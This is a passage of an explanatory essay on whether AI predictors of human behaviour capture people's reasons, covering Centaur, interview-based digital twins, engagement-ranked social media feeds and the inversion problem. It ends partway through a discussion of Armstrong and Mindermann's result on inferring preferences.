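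The critics also disagree with Binz and colleagues about what Centaur can contribute to psychology. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nobody has severely tested the model, meaning tested it for the particular effects that distinguish one psychological theory from another. It also points out that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. In O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news report for *Science*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers describes tests in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits; most people can recall about seven. The critique adds that even if Centaur behaved exactly like a person, successful prediction would not amount to an explanation.

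Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term *ascription fallacy* for the mistake of inferring that a system works in a human-like way because its results are human-like. They gave five general-purpose language models a document about the rewards in the two-step task, without training them on people's choices. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 (lower is better), close to Centaur's 0.51 and better than the specialised model's 0.61. Without the reward information, two of the models scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 for guessing.

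This comparison is inexact because Da Pelo and colleagues could not obtain the models' probabilities directly. They instead asked for each choice 150 times and counted the answers, and they caution that the resulting scores are not strictly comparable with Centaur's. They had also set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so the variation they counted may be a poor guide to the probabilities the models would have given. The experiment still suggests that a model can score fairly well without specialised training on human choices. The effect of withholding rewards was found in these five models, and does not show what Centaur relies on.

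Binz and colleagues also reported that Centaur's internal activity predicted participants' brain scans better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this similarity is only a correlation, which could arise because the model and the participants were doing the same task. This is a good reason not to treat the scans as evidence of a shared mechanism. Whether Centaur works like a brain is a separate question from whether it represents people's reasons. A superhuman memory does not rule out a model of reasons, since a detective can work out a suspect's motive using a notebook that holds far more than the suspect could remember.

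Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by publication. The original paper by Binz and colleagues describes turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step, and gives an example of how this might work. Participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in words, generated the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

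The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule, which gives some weight to both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability, scored 71.7, matching Centaur. The rule is a short description of what people take to count in favour of a product. Centaur helped the researchers find it, but they had to interpret the choices themselves.

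*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulated choices to look for theories in a similar task with finer-grained ratings. The trials were independent and participants received no feedback, so choices could not depend on earlier trials. The simulations were still useful, which suggests that Centaur has learned something about how people weigh the options within a trial, at least in tasks close to its training data.

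### Changing what gives people their reason

Removing information can show whether a predictor uses it, but not whether it uses the information as people do. A better test is to change a reason and see whether the forecasts change too, as with the two professors and their marking. Experimenters can also collect choices from new participants under the changed conditions and check whether the forecasts change in the same direction as people's behaviour and by about as much.

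Suppose researchers tell half the players that every point will add to their pay, and the other half that every point will reduce it. One machine then gives nine points and the other gives two. The choices and results so far are the same in both groups, so a rule that predicts players will repeat their last choice makes the same forecast for both. A predictor that accounts for the players' reasons should expect most people in the first group to choose the nine-point machine next, and most in the second group to choose the two-point machine. If Centaur failed to predict this difference, that would be strong evidence that it relies on a shortcut.

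A predictor should be judged against what people actually do, even when they fail to act on the reasons they have. In the cinema, stale popcorn made less difference to habitual eaters than their dislike of it would suggest, and an accurate predictor's forecasts should change just as little. The horizon task comes close to this test. People explored differently when they had more choices to make, and Centaur's own play did not change in the same way. Its forecasts for real participants might still have been sensitive to the difference, and comparing them directly under the two conditions would show whether they were.

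Centaur is trained to predict which key a participant pressed, including presses that were mistakes. In the two-step task, a player can do better by keeping track of which spaceship usually reaches which planet, but some people repeat whatever was last rewarded. When Centaur played the task on its own, its simulated players included both kinds, as well as mixtures. It can therefore correctly predict a choice that is likely to earn a person less treasure, even though the person is trying to win treasure. Other experiments in the collection asked people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Someone who always takes the smaller sum is easy to predict but may wish they were more patient.

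## Simulated individuals built from demographics, surveys and interviews

A *simulated individual*, also called a digital twin, starts from a detailed description of one real person, unlike Centaur. Researchers give the description to a language model and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Because the description can include the person's own account of why they live and vote as they do, a simulated individual is more likely to reflect their reasons than a formula that uses Likes. Researchers can also vary the description, from a few demographic facts to a two-hour interview, and measure how much each addition improves the predictions.

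### Two hours with an interviewer

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer asked them to tell their life stories, then asked about family, work, money, health, politics, religion and what they valued most. The interviews averaged about two hours and 6,500 words. The participants then completed a Big Five personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

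In the 2026 revision of the study, the researchers gave descriptions of each participant to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and told it to answer as that person. They removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated questions in the interview, which left 150. When a description included a person's survey answers, the researchers left out the ones the model had to predict.

| Information about the person | Answers matched |
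|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 35% |
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Ideology, party, race, gender and age | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations built from demographics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's agreement with their own answers on a retest. Park and colleagues also report accuracy as a share of this retest agreement, which makes every method look more accurate. On that scale the best simulation scores 92 per cent, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 per cent without using any information about the individual.

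The researchers also trained decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions, such as whether they go to church every week. The trees correctly predicted 72.6 per cent of answers from demographics and the other survey answers. They had one advantage over Claude, because they learned from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. But they are shortcut predictors and had no access to anyone's explanations, so accuracy of about 73 per cent on these questions is possible without a model of people's reasons.

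A smaller language model, trained on other participants' answers in the same way, reached 75.2 per cent with interviews and surveys and 62.2 per cent with demographics alone. Its lead over the trees may come partly from the interviews, which the trees did not have, but that would not explain what in the interviews was useful.

Park and colleagues had Claude read the transcripts of 200 participants and look for the answers to the survey questions. Participants had stated the answer to 10.5 per cent of the questions, and had stated or implied it for 41.4 per cent. The combined share was 70 per cent for questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24 per cent for social and moral attitudes. Some answers can be inferred from facts alone. Someone who has been on disability benefit for 17 years, for instance, probably has no supervisor at work. Another participant's remark about being very liberal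 on almost everything helps predict their view on the death penalty because the two are correlated, but it doesn't explain why they hold that view. The closest thing to a reason was one participant's statement that nobody should impose their principles on other people, which bears directly on whether schools should hold prayers.

The content of the interviews mattered more than the way people spoke. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a list of its main points, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Predictions from interviews were also about five percentage points more accurate than predictions from demographics on questions whose answers people had neither stated nor clearly implied. On those questions, Claude may have picked up people's reasons, or weaker correlates of their answers that the labelling missed.

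### Choices made for money

Richer descriptions did not help with economic games such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and found an average error of 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey together, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so even a much better predictor would have had limited room to improve.

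No participant had said in the interview how they would play such a game, and Claude found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5 per cent of cases. The simulated players also came closer than people did to choosing the options that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and what values they express, but not how these affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. For example, a man may sincerely call himself generous because he helps his neighbours, yet keep the whole sum when playing anonymously with a stranger.

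### Correlating across questions and across people

Suppose three people rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7, and a predictor gives the same forecast for all of them.

| | Ann | Bob | Cara | Forecast for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My family matters to me | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| I trust my neighbours | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| I enjoy paying taxes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Within each column, the forecast correlates at least .95 with that person's answers, because almost everyone cares more about their family than about paying taxes. Within each row, the forecast is the same for all three people, so it cannot show which of them trusts her neighbours most. A forecast can therefore achieve a high correlation *across questions* by matching how people in general answer, whereas a correlation *across people* measures how well it distinguishes between them.

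The .73 correlation that Park and colleagues found between people's Big Five scores and simulations built from demographics is not directly comparable to the .56 that Youyou and her co-authors obtained from Facebook Likes. Youyou's team correlated across people, one trait at a time, while Park's team correlated across the five traits of each person and then averaged over people. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, and a model can raise its within-person correlation by reproducing that pattern, without any information about the individual. The demographic simulations had an average error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. Simulations built from the interview and survey together had an average error of 0.47, so the richer data did add information about the individual.

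Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, correlated across people. They built twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms and their willingness to share a particular article. Accuracy for each prediction was

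1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale,

so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | .001 |
| None (the model's usual answer) | 0.734 | .080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | .145 |
| All personal data | 0.748 | .197 |

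The hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy. They raised the correlation to .197, but that still accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people, compared with 2 per cent for demographics. Peng and colleagues explain how one measure can improve without the other. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics both answer 3, while twins built from all the data answer 3 and 5. Every twin is wrong by one point, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

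The fully informed twins' answers were also closer to the demographic twins' answers (an average difference of 0.132 of the scale) than to the real people's (0.252). Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the twins relied heavily on demographic stereotypes. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because both kinds of twin came from the same model, and real people's answers also contain momentary lapses and changes of mind that no twin could predict. But the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which suggests they stayed too close to a typical respondent.

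Personal data helped much more in Park's study than in Peng's, partly because the studies scored predictions differently. Park's team counted only exact matches on most questions, while Peng's gave credit for near misses, which helps a predictor that stays near the middle of the scale. The questions also differed. Someone's views on abortion and religion help predict many other answers in a social survey, but they may have little to do with a reaction to a hiring algorithm. The choice of model matters less than the scoring. Park and colleagues found a similar gain with OpenAI's older GPT-4o, from 56.2 per cent with demographics to 65.6 with interviews, while Peng and colleagues tried several newer models and still got modest results.

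### More information or more relevant information

Other comparisons also suggest that the content of the information matters more than the amount. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, varied the personal data given to language models predicting Big Five answers. Data closely related to the traits did nearly as well as all the available data, and demographics did worse. In a separate set of reasoning and decision tasks, correlations across people were mostly below .30, and were no better than random for about half of the tasks. Correlations across the questions one person answered were medium to large.

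*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared how well demographics and earlier opinions help language models predict a person's votes. Nine models predicted the later votes of 5,775 users of Debate.org, a website where members debated propositions such as whether euthanasia should be legal. The macro F1 score balances success at predicting agreement with success at predicting disagreement, and guessing gives about 50. The models averaged 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with earlier opinions and 57.8 with both.

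The averages hide large differences between topics. Switching from demographics to earlier opinions helped a good deal for cars and travel, but little or not at all for politics. Malone and colleagues suggest this is because political and religious beliefs are more closely tied to social identity. That is plausible, but an earlier political opinion may also repeat information already in the profile, where users could list their ideology and religion.

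Some of a user's earlier opinions are reasons for later ones. For example, a user who does not believe in God has a reason to reject the claim that creation requires a god. Other opinions go together because the same sort of people hold them, as with views on gun control and climate change. A model can use both kinds of link in the same way, so its score does not show whether it distinguishes them.

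Even if simulated people match the real answers to each question, their full sets of answers may not be ones that any real person would give. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six language models fill in long surveys as people with given demographic attributes, then measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated one. On a scale where 1 is the distance expected from another sample of real people, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on a survey of values. A simple program that drew each answer separately, in the proportions found among real respondents, scored 1.16. The program had the advantage of using the real respondents' data, but it ignored whether anyone could hold the answers together, and it still came closer to real people than the models did in the main tests.

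### Forty-six people and twenty-five dilemmas

Many of the questions in the General Social Survey concern facts or familiar opinions. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested harder choices, where a person has to trade one value or obligation against another. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked ten open questions meant to draw out concrete stories, then three to five follow-up questions that quoted the participant's words. Each participant also answered 25 dilemmas, including everyday versions of the trolley problem and questions about dividing money. OpenAI's GPT-5 then predicted these answers.

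| Information given to GPT-5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.392 |
| Ten core questions and answers | 0.395 |
| Full interview | 0.400 |
| Interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| *Most common answer, without GPT-5* | *0.407* |

None of the interview material reliably improved on either baseline, and the results rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points. Follow-up questions adapted to the person did no better than fixed ones among the 26 participants who answered both. The same transcripts did help GPT-5 predict participants' self-reported type on the Myers-Briggs indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. With two guesses per person, the number it got right rose from 15 to 25 of the 46 people (0.326 to 0.543). Su and colleagues report that the adaptive follow-ups helped with this task.

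GPT-5 might have mispredicted answers to the dilemmas because it overlooked a relevant passage in the interview, failed to combine several passages or drew the wrong conclusion from the right one. The interview might also have contained nothing useful. To find out which, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 examine all 453 errors on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas, using the transcript, the participant's answer and GPT-5's reasoning. For 85 per cent of the errors, it found no passage that would lead a careful reader to favour the person's actual choice over the alternatives.

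Knowing the right answer may change how an auditor judges the evidence, so Su and colleagues had Claude repeat the search without seeing any answers or predictions. This time the search covered every person and every multiple-choice dilemma. Where Claude found relevant evidence, it named the option the evidence favoured. That option matched the person's choice less often than the most common answer did.

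Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews bring out traits but not the policies by which people decide. The audits are consistent with that conclusion, but some of the 85 per cent may be cases in which a participant had described a relevant value and then acted against it. This is possible because, in the audit of errors, a passage did not count as evidence if it supported GPT-5's wrong answer as strongly as the right one. Suppose a woman says that honesty matters to her more than anything, and then chooses to hide a friend's mistake from their employer. The interviewer may have failed to ask about loyalty, or the woman may have overestimated how much honesty matters to her. The audits cannot always distinguish these explanations. Both Claude and the OpenAI model that checked the labels might also miss clues that a good friend would notice.

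The sample is also small, and it is unrepresentative because the researchers recruited participants through North American campus networks and online media. The dilemmas were hypothetical. The researchers scored predictions against a single set of answers, so nobody knows how often participants would have given the same answers two weeks later. If many of them were nearly indifferent between the options, even a perfect account of their reasons would have left many of their answers unpredictable. The study is good evidence that a general one-hour interview does little to improve predictions of such answers, but a longer interview about how someone has resolved real dilemmas could help more.

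### Adding and withholding explanations

Replacing demographics with an interview adds facts, attitudes and reasons at once, so researchers cannot credit an improvement in prediction to the reasons alone. To isolate the effect of the reasons, they would have to keep the facts and attitudes the same and change only the reasons.

The OPeRA dataset, published in 2025, records what real online shoppers saw and clicked, along with questionnaire data about them and short explanations they gave while shopping. Researchers can test whether the explanations improve prediction by asking a model to predict the next click with and without them. Suppose a woman opens the page of a cheap kettle and writes that it is for her son's student flat. A model given the note might predict that she will look at cheap saucepans next, which the click alone would not suggest.

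Even this comparison would not isolate reasons completely. The note about the son also contains a fact about the purchase, and in other notes, such as "I want to check the reviews," the shopper nearly states the next click. A stricter test, like the one with the two professors, would compare two shoppers who clicked on the same kettle, one because it was cheap and the other because it was small. Swapping their explanations should swap the replacements a model predicts for them if the kettle sells out.

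In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), Lu, Huang and colleagues used a language model to write a plausible reason for each recorded action of shoppers, and found that training a model on these reasons improved its predictions. Plausible explanations can evidently help a model learn shopping patterns. But because the reasons were inferred from the behaviour rather than given by the shoppers, the improvement is not evidence that the model learned why any particular customer acted.

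Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether language models predict a person's decisions better when they see an earlier conversation with that person. A chatbot talked to 1,648 people before giving them classic decision problems, about investments or job offers, for example. In a demanding version of the conversation, it asked people to compare fictional artists by their fees and ratings, and to say which they preferred and why. Models that saw the conversation predicted the later decisions significantly better in several cases, though the results varied between problems. However, a preference for one artist gives a person little reason to choose an investment. The conversation also showed how much mental effort the person had just made, and that effort strengthened some of the biases under study,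 so the models could have used this information without using anyone's reasons.

Experiments can instead change the situation to give people a different reason to respond. One of the five experiments in the study by Park and colleagues tested how people assign blame depending on whether a harm seemed intentional. Across the five, the effects in simulations based on interviews and surveys correlated .92 with the effects in real people, but were typically about five times too large. The simulations therefore reflected which considerations influence people but exaggerated how much. However, only five experiments were tested, and all had been published, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins showed a strong preference for default options in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. Average effects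 also test how well a model captures people in general, rather than what moves a particular person.

### Whether people know their own reasons

All these tests rely on people's accounts of themselves, which may be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what causes their judgements, and instead infer it from common beliefs about what influences people. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

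The position of the stockings was a cause of the choice, but it was not anyone's reason. A shopper who said her pair felt softer may have described her reason correctly without knowing why it felt softer. So the experiment shows that a sincere explanation, like those of the popcorn eaters, can leave out a factor that a predictor would need. It does not show that people are always wrong about their reasons.

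Choice-blindness experiments cast doubt on the reasons people give for their choices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which cannot have been their reasons for choosing the other face.

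In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found a similar result for moral opinions. They secretly reversed the meaning of some statements that participants had just rated. Most participants accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and many then argued for it. An interviewer could easily have recorded such an argument as the person's reason.

These experiments show that people can invent a reason without noticing, but not how often they do so when nobody has deceived them. Most people also care little which of two similar faces they choose, and may not have much of a reason for their choice. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues gave the same survey answer two weeks later about four times out of five, so most of their attitudes were not made up on the spot. Someone who left the church after years of doubt probably knows more about her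 reasons than a shopper knows about why he chose a pair of stockings.

If people often explain themselves using common beliefs about human motives, their explanations may add little to what a language model has already learned from its training text. That could be part of why the interviews did not help Su and colleagues predict people's choices in dilemmas. Stated reasons may also fail to improve predictions because people reported the wrong ones, so such a failure does not show that reasons are irrelevant to choice. Even when stated reasons do improve predictions, the model may not have found the reasons people acted on, because an invented explanation can still reveal a fact or an attitude. An invented explanation may also shape what the person does next, if she starts to live up to it.

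### What people say they value

Park's interviewer ended by asking participants what they hoped for in the next few years and what they valued most in life. Their answers are much better evidence of the preferences they endorse than a record of clicks or key presses, though people can be mistaken about their own hopes and values. A simulated individual that repeats these answers adds nothing to what the person already said. If it goes further, for example by saying whether the person should move closer to an ageing parent, it is making a prediction that the survey scores do not test.

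The example from Peng and colleagues also shows a limit in predicting how people feel. Twins can correctly indicate that one woman feels less in control of her life than another and still be wrong about whether either is doing badly. When the aim is to help a particular woman, the level matters at least as much as the ranking. Su and colleagues advise against letting simulated individuals make value-laden decisions for people. A person who is awake and well can at least overrule her twin, but the incapacitated patients whose treatment wishes other systems are designed to predict cannot.

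## Recommender systems that predict clicks

A *recommender system* is a program that picks or orders items for someone who could never look through them all. One example is the software that selects posts for social media users. When users scroll past a post, the software records that too and uses it to make the next selection. Recommender systems work mainly from records of what people chose before. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, point out that this usually involves an unstated assumption that people want what they choose.

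### Ranking by predicted engagement

*Engagement* is anything a user does in response to a post. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. These included retweeting it, replying to it, watching its video and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Agan and colleagues cite a newspaper report that TikTok ranked videos by a weighted average of predicted likes, comments and playing time. In outline, a ranking of this kind gives each post a score

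w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where each p is the predicted probability of one response and each w is a weight that the company chooses. The post with the highest score goes to the top.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 30 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. A post insulting the party the user votes for has a 5 per cent chance of a like and an 8 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85 and appears above the photo.

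A recommender system can accurately predict that a user will reply to a post, whether the user writes to thank somebody or to shout at them. It is trained to predict the reply itself, so its training does not directly reward distinguishing the two. To that extent it is a shortcut predictor, like the regression on Facebook Likes. People still decide which actions count and whether they count for or against a post, as they did with the variables in Dawes's formulas, and here an angry reply counts in the post's favour.

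### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more food accordingly. The manufacturer earns money only by selling pantries, so it wants owners to be pleased enough to buy another one or tell their friends. The pantry reliably restocks milk and orders samples of new foods that the owner turns out to like. But she cannot resist Doritos, a brand of crisps. She used to keep a few small bags in the house, as a compromise between eating too many and giving them up. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more of those, and she ends up eating far more crisps than she wants to. Its forecasts are correct, because she eats whatever crisps are in front of her, but they predict what she will eat rather than what she wants to eat.

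Kleinberg and colleagues call this an *inversion problem*, a task in which the goal is to infer an unmeasured mental state from behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return, but the crew want to know how far away the nearest object is. They can convert times into distances because physics supplies a formula for the speed of sound in water, based on temperature, pressure and salinity. Without that formula, recording more echoes would not help. Similarly, more click data improves forecasts of clicking but does not show how clicking depends on what people want.

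The problem also arises when software imitates experts. Developers usually use radiologists' reports to train programs that read X-rays, because they rarely have an independent record of what was wrong with each patient. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. A program that predicts their reports perfectly will reproduce those errors, even though the hospital wanted the radiologists' considered judgement.

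Kleinberg and colleagues use "preference" to mean what someone would choose with more deliberation, which is close to an endorsed preference. They concede that nobody can hope to measure "true" preferences, and that automatic behaviour often serves people well. They also think inversion problems may be much more common than tasks where predicting behaviour is enough, but they base this on examples that came to mind rather than a count.

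A partial explanation of why people click can still be useful. People tend to click on the top results of a web search even when better ones appear lower down. Once researchers had measured this tendency with eye-tracking studies, engineers could allow for it when they used clicks to improve the ranking, without knowing everything about what the searcher wanted.

### Posts and friends on Facebook

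Agan and colleagues looked for a gap between engagement and preference by comparing two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed orders posts from a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about responding to a post. The researchers expected quick responses to favour the user's own group more than careful choices do, so they expected News Feed to show more of this bias.

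In the American part of the study, 662 users shared their screens in video calls. An interviewer recorded who wrote the first 60 posts in the feed, and the user rated how much they wanted to see each one, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. The users did not know the study was about race. Facebook generally placed posts higher when users rated them higher. But among equally rated posts, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average than those by other friends. Own-race friends' posts in the lowest quarter of ratings appeared about as high as other friends' posts in the second-lowest quarter. The ratings did not differ detectably between the two groups of friends.

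A smaller study of 200 users in India found a similar gap of 1.11 places between posts by friends of the user's own religion, Hindu or Muslim, and posts by other friends. For suggested friends, the researchers detected no bias in either country. The American data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places, but the Indian data are consistent with one of up to 0.84 places.

The comparison between the two algorithms is weaker than it appears. For suggested friends, the researchers asked how familiar the user was with each person, not how much the user wanted to add them. If users know more people of their own race, adjusting for familiarity could hide the algorithm's tendency to suggest such people. Agan and colleagues note that the two algorithms differ in other ways and that they could not inspect either one.

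In an experiment designed to isolate the effect of haste, 981 people chose films recommended by strangers. The researchers attached names at random to real reviews, so each name suggested the reviewer's race and sex but had nothing to do with the film. Some participants had fifteen minutes and a calm clock display, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the reviewer belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for those with plenty of time. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher.

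A second experiment with 753 white men did not confirm the effect on people's choices. Their bias was 0.5 points when hurried and 0.8 when not, neither reliably different from zero. The algorithm trained on the hurried choices was still more biased than the one trained on the unhurried choices (3.3 places versus 1.9). Agan and colleagues explain that averaging over many choices makes a small bias easier to detect. That does not explain why hurried choices that were no more biased should produce a more biased algorithm, so the evidence that haste is the cause is mixed. The gap between News Feed's ranking and users' ratings exists whether or not haste is the cause.

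### Twitter's ranking and its users' ratings

Milli and colleagues tested whether ranking tweets by predicted engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

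Users rated the algorithm's tweets higher, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm's ten would be rated higher than a random one from the most recent ten about 52 per cent of the time. For political tweets, users rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower, and the equivalent figure is about 45 per cent. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it increased use without selecting tweets that people valued much more.

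The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel less angry, sad and anxious, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring users back and that companies keep the rankings that do so.

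The researchers then built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, less hostility and fewer partisan tweets than the algorithm's selection. But nearly all of the drop in partisan tweets came from removing tweets by the user's opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

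This differs from what Agan and colleagues found on Facebook, where people's considered ratings were less biased towards their own race or religion than the feed was. People seem to favour their own side in politics partly on purpose, so their preferences can still be biased after reflection. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm had also selected about half of the tweets available for the third timeline, and with a larger selection, users might have chosen more civil tweets from the other side.

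### Ranking by stated preference

More recent tests have built feeds from what people say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, and the researchers compared these with a feed that maximised engagement. Ranking by engagement was worse than chance at reproducing the participants' order, on a measure of overlap that gives more weight to the top of the list. The participants' feeds also contained about as much news from across the political divide as the engagement feed did, unlike the timelines that Milli and colleagues built. Asking people to arrange a whole feed may bring out a wish for variety that they do not express when they rate one tweet at a time.

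How researchers ask users about their preferences also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds based on an interview about the user's preferences with feeds based on a structured form the user filled in. Just under half of the people interviewed, 48 per cent, preferred the resulting feed to a standard one, while 29 per cent preferred the standard one and 23 per cent had no preference. Among those who used the form, 33 per cent preferred the resulting feed, 28 per cent preferred the standard one and 37 per cent had no preference, and the difference between the two feeds was not statistically significant.

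Other researchers rank posts by the values the posts express. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people saw their Twitter feeds in two orders, one based on engagement and the other on a value they had rated highly, and said which contained more posts reflecting that value. This tests whether people can recognise their values in a feed, but not whether they are more satisfied with it.

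Companies cannot ask every user about every post. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a sample and applying the results to similar people and items. If the survey finds that fifty-year-old pantry owners regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week and that teenage athletes don't, the pantry can treat new owners accordingly. This method targets stated preferences, but it relies on another shortcut, judging a person by similar people, and a fifty-year-old marathon runner may have no regrets.

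### Separating value from temptation

Kleinberg and colleagues also propose comparing kinds of behaviour that differ in how automatic they are. The comparison works only with an assumption about how behaviour depends on preference, as a small example shows. Suppose the probability that someone clicks on a celebrity gossip story is

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v + t)),

where v is how much they value reading it on reflection and t is how strongly the headline tempts them. For Maya, v is 1.4 and t is 0. For Leo, v is −0.6 and t is 2.0, so he would rather not read such stories. The sum is 1.4 in both cases, and both of them click with probability 0.80. A system that observed a million clicks from each would know this figure very precisely and still could not tell them apart.

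Now suppose the site also lets readers choose the evening before which stories to receive in the morning, and that this halves the temptation.

| | Value | Temptation | Clicks at once | Chooses the evening before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1.4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Leo | −0.6 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Leo's two probabilities differ, which shows that something other than value affects his clicks. To find his value, write L₁ for v + t and L₂ for v + t/2. The system can calculate both from the observed probabilities, and for Leo they are 1.4 and 0.4. Then

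v = 2L₂ − L₁ = 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.6.

The calculation assumes that choosing the evening before halves the temptation. If choosing early removed all the temptation, Leo's value would be L₂, or 0.4, and he would be glad to read the stories after all. If it removed only a quarter, his value would be −2.6. The observed probabilities are the same in all three cases. Agan and colleagues suggest such a correction for News Feed, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that it needs a mathematical theory of automatic behaviour, which psychology mostly lacks. If people's answers are trustworthy, small surveys can help by showing how far each kind of behaviour departs from what people say they want.

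### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a complete record of someone's behaviour would not remove the need for such assumptions. In the paper's setup, an observer knows a person's *policy* π, which states what the person would do in every possible situation, and can therefore predict every action perfectly. A *reward function* R represents the person's goals by giving a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* p is the person's decision procedure, including any biases, and turns goals into behaviour. The observer has to find a pair (p, R) that fits the policy, meaning that p(R) = π.

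Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the goal is. Armstrong and Mindermann call some of the fitting pairs degenerate. The pantry owner's behaviour fits all of the following:

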